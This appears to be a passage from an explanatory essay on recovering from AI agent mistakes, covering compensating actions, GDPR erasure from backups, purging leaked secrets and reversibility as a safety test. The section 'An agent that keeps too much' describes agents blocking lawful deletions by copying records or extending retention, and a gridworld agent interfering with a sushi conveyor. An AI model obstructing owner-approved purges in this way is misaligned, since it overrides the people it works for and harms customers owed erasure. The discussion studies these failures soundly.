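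Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, tested SagaLLM against a system of their own. RAC logs every tool call, and if a task fails beyond repair, it runs the compensating steps in reverse order. On simulated customer service, where the instructions allowed an agent to hand over a case it couldn't handle, SagaLLM succeeded in 97 to 100 percent of runs. The researchers then wrote three problems with failures that the task description didn't mention, and ran each one three times:

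| Problem | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily, so trying again works | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines break down permanently, so the agent has to give up cleanly | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails, so the agent has to cancel the other two | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

In an extra run of the problem with permanent breakdowns, with no token limit, SagaLLM kept replanning and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. In a real system, each compensation could have incurred a fee or sent someone a cancellation notice. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, both systems failed all three attempts at the flight problem. Three attempts are very few, and the comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM, because its published code didn't run and the makers of a rival system had to modify it.

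If RAC finds no compensating step for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this default because raising an error for every such tool would block harmless ones, such as a command that prints text. But a tool that sends email has no compensating step either, so RAC would behave as if there were nothing to repair. Waghmare and Sufi instead treat unknown tools as irreversible, which is safer but interrupts people more. A person can avoid both problems by labeling the tools in advance.

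The compensating step can also fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) describes it as a separate operation with its own permissions and dependencies. An agent may have permission to book a flight but not to cancel one. It may also miss a booking that needs cancelling, because an error message doesn't prove that the booking failed. The airline may have accepted the booking even though its reply was lost, so the agent has to check with the airline before deciding what to compensate.

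Where no compensation exists, the user should at least be able to choose which loss to accept. In Bhatia and Neuman's main example, an agent pays a holding deposit on a flat, which the user forfeits if the application isn't completed. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor stops the transaction, which protects the data but costs the user the deposit. Bhatia and Neuman argue that the system should first have told the user what had been done, what it could undo, what was pending and what was irreversible. The user might then have negotiated or chosen to hand over the data.

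### When permanent deletion is right

Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the GDPR, gives people "the right to obtain from the controller the erasure of personal data" about them "without undue delay". The controller is the organisation responsible for the data. The right applies only on certain grounds, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose, or when the person withdraws the consent the organisation relied on.

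The UK has kept the same article in its own law. According to *Right to erasure*, guidance from the country's data protection regulator, the ICO, an organisation must respond to a request within one month, which it can extend by two months in complex cases. If the request is valid and no exemption applies, the organisation must take steps to erase the data from backups as well as the live system.

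Removing one customer's data from an old backup is often impractical, and the ICO allows the data to stay there until an established schedule overwrites it, provided the organisation puts it "beyond use" and tells the customer clearly what will happen. Earlier ICO guidance, which Technology Law Dispatch's *The UK Information Commissioner's Office issues new guidance* (2012) summarises, set four conditions for treating data as beyond use: the organisation must not intend to use it, must not give it to any other organisation, must protect it properly, and must commit to deleting it when that becomes technically feasible.

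Poland's regulator is less flexible. In November 2025 it stated that organisations must delete the data from backups too and should use backup systems that make this possible, according to ODO 24's *Data deletion from backups*. A firm with customers in several countries should therefore find out which rule applies before it chooses how long to keep backups.

A restore can also reverse a lawful erasure. If the shop erases a customer's record on Monday and restores Sunday's copy on Wednesday, her record is back in the live database. The shop can keep a list of erased customer numbers outside the database, without names or addresses, and repeat those erasures after a restore, before it reopens.

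Jisc's *GDPR* (2017) advises that organisations need to keep a backup only for about as long as it takes to discover that data is missing. The retention rule, R ≥ a + D + L, gives nearly the same period as a minimum. For personal data, that period should also be close to the maximum, because a firm can hardly justify keeping a backup after its purpose has ended.

Other legal duties require a firm to keep data. In one of the ICO's examples, a former employee asks a company to erase everything it holds about him. The company can refuse because it has to report salaries to the tax authority, or if it needs the data for a legal claim. An agent therefore shouldn't carry out every erasure request it reads.

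Version history can be another reason to delete data. If a developer commits a file containing a password for the payment company's service, then removes the file in a new commit, anyone with a copy of the repository can still find the password in the older version. The developer should first change the password, which makes every copy of the old one useless. A customer's medical details can't be replaced like this, so if the file contains those, the team has to rewrite the history, remove the old objects with the clean-up commands that normally endanger a user's work, and ask everyone with a copy to do the same.

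### An agent that keeps too much

An agent told to preserve every means of recovery may try to prevent such deletions. It could copy old customer records to another folder before a scheduled purge, or lengthen the retention window. The expiry alarm recommended earlier could cause the same problem if it automatically delayed each copy's expiry.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* demonstrates this kind of interference in a simulated restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent only has to walk to a goal, but when it is penalized for any irreversible change from the starting state, it goes out of its way to take the dish off the belt.

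An agent can also keep data without trying to. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that retain information between tasks, warns that a deleted record can survive in data derived from it. If the shop's agent has summarised a customer's complaints in its notes, erasing her row in the database leaves the summary behind. The inventory of copies should include the agent's notes, so that a purge reaches them too.

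An authorised exception is one way to resolve the conflict. The owner approves a particular permanent deletion, and the approval names the records, the copies and the approver. The approval has to come from outside the agent, because anyone who wants to destroy a customer's account could send an erasure request in her name. The ICO lets organisations ask for identification when they have doubts. It also says that a request can reach any employee and needn't mention Article 17. An agent that answers the shop's email may be the first to see a request, so it should recognise it and pass it on at once.

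Delayed deletion leaves time to correct a wrong erasure. But if the shop soft-deletes the record for a week, the nightly backups still include it during that time, so the waiting period W adds to the retention window R:

time until the last copy is gone = W + R

Suppose a customer asks a shop to erase their data on 3 September. The ICO's deadline for responding is 3 October. If the shop waits 7 days before deleting the data and keeps each backup for 14 days, the last copy disappears on 24 September. If it keeps backups for 30 days, the last copy disappears on 10 October, a week after the deadline. In that case, the shop has to put the remaining copies beyond use and tell the customer about them, or choose shorter periods.

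The third remedy is to judge the agent against the inaction baseline described earlier. A purge that was going to run anyway then counts as normal, so the agent has no reason to stop it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) points out that this baseline fails when the outcome of doing nothing is bad. For example, the schedule may contain a mistake, or a purge may be about to destroy evidence that the firm needs in court. The agent should report such a problem to a person rather than block the purge itself.

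The baseline should use the schedule the owner approved before the session. Otherwise an agent could add a purge and have it count as normal. An individual erasure request that arrives during the session isn't in that schedule, so it still needs an authorised exception. A short delay is useful in both cases if the legal deadline allows it.

### What the test does well

The main advantage of the recoverability test is still that nobody has to predict every way data might be lost. A backup the agent can't reach protects the orders from a wrong `DELETE`, a faulty script and commands nobody has thought of yet.

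The test also gives people time to find mistakes. A filter has to allow or block a command before it runs, based only on the command and its predicted effects, but someone who opens the orders table the next day can see what actually happened. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes ten records a month, and the staff discover and restore nine of them while a good copy still exists. The shop then permanently loses one record a month instead of ten, even though the agent is no more accurate.

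Waghmare and Sufi's position, that reversibility doesn't replace severity, fits the four cases better than Bhatia and Neuman's. Bhatia and Neuman propose that reversibility should be the main factor in deciding how confident an agent must be before it acts, because it determines whether a mistake has any remedy. An agent that followed this proposal would need great confidence to erase the printer log, but little to change a price that it could change back, even if hundreds of customers were about to pay it.

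Bhatia and Neuman also worry that easy recovery could make people careless. Developers may let agents act on weaker evidence so that users see fewer confirmation requests. Safety engineers call this risk compensation, as when drivers with better brakes drive faster. The effect is disputed even for cars, and they haven't measured it for agents. They suggest that each rollback should permanently lower the reputation score of the agent that caused it. An owner can more simply count the restores each month. If the number rises after the firm relaxes its approval rules, the agent is making more mistakes, and some of the next ones may involve an email or a payment that a restore can't undo.
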